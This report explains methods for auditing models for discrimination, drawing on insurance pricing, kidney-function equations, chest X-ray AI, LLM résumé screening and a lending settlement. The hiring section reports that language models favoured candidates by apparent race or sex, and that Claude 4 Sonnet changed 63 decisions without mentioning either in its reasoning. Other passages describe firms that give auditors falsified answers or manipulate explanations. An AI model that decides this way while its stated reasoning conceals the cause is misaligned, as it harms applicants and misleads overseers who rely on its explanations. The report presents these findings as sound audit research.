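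Errors of this size could easily move a firm across a 5% margin. A larger sample doesn't help, because it only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. An insurer could pass an equivalence test with high statistical confidence and still have an unacceptable gap. Some researchers therefore report the range of gaps consistent with the data, but that range may be too wide to show whether the gap is acceptable.

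*Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) proposes a way to avoid inferring race. A trusted third party holds a deliberately scrambled version of customers' true characteristics and trains the pricing model, so the insurer never sees them. Random errors at a known rate are much easier to correct than errors that depend on people's addresses. If the third party flipped D at random for 20% of customers in the worked example, the gap of 66 in the blind price would appear as 39.6. Dividing by 0.6 (1 minus twice the error rate) would recover the 66. The method also has a version for unknown error rates, but someone still has to persuade customers to reveal the characteristic.

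### Firms that recognise an audit

A firm that notices it is being audited could give the auditor fairer answers than it gives its customers. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, study a firm that starts falsifying its answers once the auditor's running estimate of the gap between groups looks bad. Their audit picks the most informative comparisons between people from different groups, and it still works if the firm falsifies each comparison with a probability below one half. It can therefore handle occasional tampering, but a firm could falsify its answers more often than that. An auditor can also easily compare some of the quotes with what similar customers actually paid.

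### Learning from past outputs alone

Sometimes an auditor has only a file of past cases with the model's outputs. If the file includes the barred factor, the auditor can still run the parity test. It is much harder to tell which inputs affected the outputs, because the auditor can't change an input and run the model again.

A common workaround is to train a second model to imitate the first and then analyse the imitation. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, show that the explanation then depends on which imitation the auditor builds. Their own method instead measures how much each feature helps to predict the recorded outputs. It fits a sum of separate terms, one per feature, and randomly hides some of the features during training:

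$$C(x) \approx F\Big(\sum_{j \in J} f_j(x_j) + G\Big) \quad \text{for every subset } J \text{ of features}.$$

Here $C(x)$ is the recorded output, $G$ is the best guess when nothing is known about the case, and $F$ turns the sum into a probability if the output is yes or no. The importance of feature $j$ is $f_j(x_j)$, which is roughly how much the guess should change once the feature's value is known.

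The method can include factors that the model never received. Rawal and colleagues tried it on a résumé filter built with an OpenAI model, adding the candidates' race, gender and political preferences to the analysis. These were relatively unimportant for predicting the filter's choices, though the analysis could still have missed an effect on a few candidates.

Rawal and colleagues make no causal claims for the method, and the worked example shows why an auditor shouldn't either. If the fit minimises squared error and hides each feature half the time, then for a customer with X = 1 and D = 1, X gets an importance of about 50 and D about 18, although D has no effect on the blind price. D's importance, like its conditional Shapley value of 16.5, would be the same if D had no effect on cost.

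For proxies, it matters more whether the file also records what happened afterwards. An auditor with old claims and data on D could run the cost regression and find the drop from 110 to 50. The auditor could not find this drop from new quotes alone, however many they collected.

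## Correcting a model and documenting the result

Once an auditor has shown that 60 of the 110 the insurer adds for X comes from D, the insurer could switch to the discrimination-free price, which adds only 50 for X. It could also delete X along with D and charge everyone 175.

| Price | Added for X | Gap between customers with and without D | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 110 | 66 | 40 |
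| Discrimination-free | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Without X or D | 0 | 0 | 68 |

Deleting X also removes X's own effect on cost, which a ban on proxies doesn't require. It closes the gap completely only because this insurer has no other features. If a real insurer deleted X and retrained its model, some of the weight would move to other features that correlate with X, so the insurer would have to repeat the proxy test on the new model.

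### Deleting race from the kidney equation

Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood from the patient's age, sex and creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Until 2021, the standard US equation multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in earlier studies had more creatinine on average than others with the same kidney function. The multiplier made Black patients' kidneys look healthier. That mattered for transplants because a patient who isn't on dialysis starts accumulating waiting time only when the estimate falls to 20 or below. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got 20.9 and didn't start accumulating waiting time.

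The research group that developed the equation compared two ways of removing race. The first deletes only the race multiplier. The second fits a new equation to the old data without race as an input, and this equation became the new standard. The group tested the original equation and both revisions on 4,050 people whose kidney function it had measured directly. The table also gives each version's estimate for a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.2 mg/dl.

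| Equation | Estimate if he is Black | Estimate if he is not | Median error, Black participants | Median error, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With race | 81 | 70 | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| Multiplier deleted | 70 | 70 | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| Refitted without race | 74 | 74 | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the multiplier and refitting the model both pass the test for a banned input, but both also increase the difference in error between the groups from 3.2 to 7.6. Deletion leaves nearly all of the error on Black patients, while refitting splits it between the groups.

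Refitting also reduced the amount by which the equation lowers the estimate for each year of age, from 0.71% to 0.62%. In the data used for fitting, Black participants were 53 on average and the others 44, so the age term probably absorbed a little of the effect of race, as X absorbed part of D's.

A better remedy was to measure cystatin C, a protein in the blood, as well as creatinine. Equations that use both substances and omit race were more accurate than the new creatinine equations and had smaller differences between the groups. The meta-analysis *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* pooled tests of equations that use both substances, some with a race term and some without. The average error was −1.8 for both Black and non-Black participants, although the interval for Black participants was wide (−6.1 to 2.6).

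### Effects on the transplant waiting list

From 27 July 2022, the US transplant network banned race-based estimates of kidney function. Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, compared the two years before the ban with the two years after. The share of kidney transplants that went to Black recipients rose from 28.4% to 30.2%. Among those recipients, the share who got a kidney before starting dialysis rose from 11.5% to 15.0%. A newly listed Black candidate's chance of receiving a deceased donor's kidney within a year rose from 23.7% to 26.9%.

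The ban can't account for all of this increase. Asian candidates' chance rose by just as much, from 18.0% to 21.3%, although the old equation had never applied the multiplier to them. The period also overlaps with a second policy, which from January 2023 required transplant programmes to find Black candidates whom the old equation had delayed and credit them with the waiting time they had lost.

The evidence for this second policy is better because it includes a comparison group. HealthDay's *Wait-time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants in Black individuals* (2026) describes Khazanchi and colleagues' study of 181,314 candidates. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received extra waiting time, a median of 1.7 years. The policy's start coincided with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and no significant change among other candidates.

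Many eligible patients received no extra waiting time, often because their old test results were missing. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 274 Black patients at one hospital were eligible, but 38% lacked the required laboratory records and only 40% received the extra time. Correcting past decisions requires the original inputs as well as a new equation. OPTN tightened its requirements for programmes in 2025, according to its *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025).

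### Constraining training

A chest X-ray has no race column to delete, so developers change how the network learns. Some methods give extra weight to groups that are rare or on which the network does badly. Another, *adversarial training*, adds a second network that learns to predict the patient's group from the first network's internal state. The first network then learns to minimise

$$L_{\text{disease}} - \lambda\, L_{\text{group}},$$

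where $L_{\text{disease}}$ is its own error and $L_{\text{group}}$ is the second network's error. A larger λ hides the group better but usually costs some accuracy.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang et al., 2024) examines 3,456 networks trained on X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, covering four diagnoses, four demographic attributes and six training methods. With ordinary training, the share of enlarged hearts that a network missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Reweighting and adversarial training could close this gap while keeping AUROC similar.

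Other measures got worse. In networks that judge whether an X-ray is free of disease, smaller gaps in error rates between groups came with larger gaps in *calibration*, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual rates. Arithmetic explains why some trade-off like this is unavoidable. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) describes a test on X-rays in which 20.5% of women's images and 30.9% of men's showed fluid in the lungs, after the researchers removed half of the positive images of women. If a network's internal state contained no information about sex, its average predicted risk would be the same for both sexes, so the errors in the two averages would add up to at least 10.4 percentage points. The paper argues that removing demographic information can create new bias, and this is one way that could happen.

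Constraints can also harm the people they are meant to protect. Grabowicz and colleagues point out that forcing a hiring model to select men and women at equal rates could count against women with short hair or programming skills, because both are more common among men. *Stride-Net* (2026) describes another risk, "leveling down", in which a model becomes equally bad for everyone.

### Corrected models at new hospitals

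Yang and colleagues then tested their networks on X-rays from other hospitals. Networks that were more accurate on MIMIC-CXR were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness did not carry over reliably. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, networks with smaller fairness gaps on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In another 3, the gaps on MIMIC-CXR and elsewhere were positively but weakly related.

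For example, one network was trained on CheXpert to recognise X-rays without disease. On that dataset, it wrongly labelled sick men and sick women as disease-free at almost the same rate. On MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a different hospital, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. No test at the first hospital could have revealed this difference.

Later papers repeat the warning when summarising earlier research. *Stride-Net* says fairness improvements for chest X-ray models are often "inconsistent or brittle" across datasets, and *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) says removing demographic information from a model's internal state doesn't guarantee fair behaviour. A hospital that buys a corrected model should therefore measure the model's error rates by group on its own patients, and repeat the measurement when its scanners or patient population change.

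### Choosing among equally accurate models

A developer with many trained models can also pick one that relies less on the factor, without changing any of them. Yang and colleagues tested eight selection rules on 42 combinations of outside dataset, diagnosis and attribute, considering only networks whose AUROC was close to the best. Choosing the network whose internal state contained the least information about the patient's group led to smaller gaps at other hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap on MIMIC-CXR.

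Part of this may be luck. The developer chooses from up to 216 networks for each diagnosis and attribute, and the smallest gap is probably due in part to the particular patients in the test. The same can happen when a lender searches hundreds of models for a less discriminatory alternative. In both cases, the final check needs data that was not used to choose the model.

The result is consistent with the earlier evidence that a model can encode race without using it. A network that encodes little about a group has little information to misuse when conditions change, whether or not it used that information before. But the evidence for the result is weaker than it looks. Only one of the outside datasets recorded race, and the paper's p-value of about 10⁻⁹⁴ for the comparison is too small to come from 42 combinations. It seems to come from treating 1,000 random resamples of those combinations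 as separate observations.

### Editing the internal state of a hiring model

The easiest remedy for bias in a language model is to tell it not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions. They gave models real résumés, changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked whether to interview the candidate. In a bare prompt, the instructions nearly eliminated the gaps in interview recommendations between these groups.

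The gaps came back when the prompt included details that a real employer might add. With the company's name and location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page, the racial gap in one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but the gaps returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates and women, even after the researchers deleted the phrases about diversity from Meta's text.

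Karvonen and Marks then edited the internal states of four open models. They found the direction *u* that separates the average internal states for the two groups, using invented scenarios rather than the résumés, and replaced each state *v* with

$$v' = v - (u \cdot v - b)\,u,$$

where *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. Ordinary projection is the same formula with *b* = 0. That version left Google's Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, whereas moving every state to the midpoint did not.

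The edit brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in an alumni group at a historically Black college, although the researchers had found the direction without using colleges. This is an advantage over deleting names, which would have left the college in place. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for two of the models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma 3 models.

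Because these gaps are averages, a re-test should also count how many pairs of otherwise identical résumés get different answers. The study covered only two races and two sexes, and its prompts had no detailed job descriptions. Employers now have newer models, so the size of the original gaps is weak evidence about current systems.

Other attempts have gone less well. Karvonen and Marks cite work by Nguyen and Tan, whose edits removed about half of the racial bias in two smaller models but transferred poorly to differently worded prompts. Ahsan and Wallace had little success with race-related latents in clinical notes. An edit that works in hiring may not work elsewhere, so developers have to test it again with the prompts and documents people actually use.

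### What Massachusetts required of a student lender

In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025). Earnest denies the allegations, which the office sets out in the settlement, an *Assurance of Discontinuance*.

The first concerns the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used this feature until September 2017. The office alleged that using it made the model more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. An applicant with a perfect payment record could lose points because other people from the same college had defaulted.

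The office also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for unequal outcomes. Company policy required someone to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion was lawful, but the officer never received a certificate. Earnest built a later model partly to replicate the decisions of the earlier system, which the office considered arbitrary and unfair.

The third complaint was about rejection notices. When employees turned down an applicant, they picked the reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu left out educational features that the models used, so when the real reason was missing, employees chose another. Later, a program generated the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one, and an employee then had to guess why the model had rejected the applicant.

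Under the settlement, Earnest may not use the Cohort Default Rate or a college's rank as inputs. It must test its lending models every year, and again after events such as an update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must keep a record of each model's algorithm, training data, parameters, dates of use and test results. For each application, it must also keep the inputs, the prediction, the decision and, if it made the loan, the repayment history.

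The settlement gives no figure for the racial gap or for how much of the Cohort Default Rate's weight came from race. The rate might also predict default in its own right, as X predicts cost. The repayment histories would help test this, but the required records don't include race, so Earnest would have to infer it.

### What the record should hold

A record should let someone else repeat the test and see what it left out. The insurer's might look like this.

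| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule and question | The rule bans proxies, whatever the intent. How much of the charge for X comes from D? |
| Model version | Identifier, training data, random seed and dates of use |
| Method | Regression of actual costs on X, with and without D |
| Correlated inputs | The coefficient with D compares customers who have the same D |
| Result | 110 without D and 50 with it, so 60 comes from D |
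| Retrained models | The range of that 60 over 25 models with different seeds |
| Threshold | The largest acceptable amount, with the date on which the insurer chose it |
| Correction and re-test | The new price adds 50 for X; the gap falls from 66 to 30, and the error rises from 40 to 50 |
| Known gaps | D is missing for some customers; nobody tested combinations of features |

The date on the threshold shows whether the insurer chose it before seeing the result of 60. For an equivalence test, the record should also include the sample size and the reason for the margin. The inventory that Earnest has to keep does not include retraining, although retraining would show whether last year's result is likely to hold for next year's model.

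In the checklist in *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) asks for a record of every update, what changed and how the change affects the model's output. The regulator also asks who is responsible for checking the explanations.

Failed tests belong in the record too. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting negative cases and running each method on a random model for comparison. The chest X-ray study showed how much a comparison with control networks can change the conclusion.

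### Shapley values as reasons for a refusal

Regulation B doesn't mention Shapley values, but its commentary accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes.

For a score that adds up points, interventional Shapley values give the same results, because each value is the number of points by which the applicant falls short of the average on that feature. This requires the lender to use one of the averages in the commentary, such as the average for applicants who just passed.

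With other models, the match can fail. Suppose a lender's model awards 100 points to people who have both a steady income and a long credit history, and none to anyone else. An applicant with neither scores 0. If the baseline is someone who has both, each feature has a Shapley value of −50. The notice would list both reasons, and both are true, yet an applicant who found a steady job would still score 0. The notice is probably adequate, since the duty is to explain the refusal rather than to give advice, but it would be more honest to say that the two features earn points only in combination.

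Conditional Shapley values and averages over retrained models are unsuitable for the notice, since either can attribute a decision to a feature that the deployed model doesn't use. Even correct values don't help if they can't be stated in the notice, as with Earnest's drop-down menu.

Massachusetts set a stricter standard for Earnest than the federal rule does. Earnest must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for lending and to check that each reason on every notice is accurate. One check is to raise the named features to the baseline, separately and together, and rerun the model. If the score barely moves, the reason is wrong. In its checklist, the ICO says that tools for explaining opaque models won't give a full picture, and it asks organisations to explain this limitation to the people affected.

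A lender has a good case that it meets the federal duty if it uses interventional Shapley values from the deployed model, states its baseline and runs this check. A lender that uses a simple points system hardly needs Shapley values.

### What the tester needs access to

Karvonen and Marks measured racial gaps in commercial models by changing the names on résumés, a test that required only the models' outputs. Editing a model's internals helped them correct the bias, but they could do this only with open models. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, but never mentioned either in its reasoning.

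| What the tester has | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs for inputs that the tester chooses | Whether a feature or a clue such as a name changes decisions | How much of a permitted feature's weight comes from a barred factor |
| Past cases with outcomes and the barred factor | How much of that weight is proxying | How the model would treat cases unlike those on file |
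| Weights and internal states | Whether erasing a factor inside the model changes its output | Whether the factor predicts real outcomes |
| Development records and messages | Why developers chose a feature, and whether they tested it | How much the feature moves the output |

Full access means having all four. Past cases are more useful than weights and internal states for identifying proxies, because the insurer's formula alone isn't enough to find the 60. Development records matter most where a rule depends on intent, but at Earnest they also exposed problems that no query to a model would have found. Those records included chats in which employees discussed individual underwriters' biases.

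Evidence from a model's internals also needs more checking than it usually gets. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how the same network worked. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the two impossible to compare.

People who control a model can also manipulate its explanations to hide its use of a feature, so a regulator shouldn't rely on explanations that the company supplies. The company should still run its own tests, since it knows the system best and can fix problems early. But someone with no stake in the result should repeat them on the deployed model, with inputs that the company didn't choose. The Earnest settlement partly provides for this independent testing. Earnest may review its own compliance without hiring an outsider, but it must hand over raw data on Massachusetts customers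 on request, so the Attorney General's Office can do the calculations itself.
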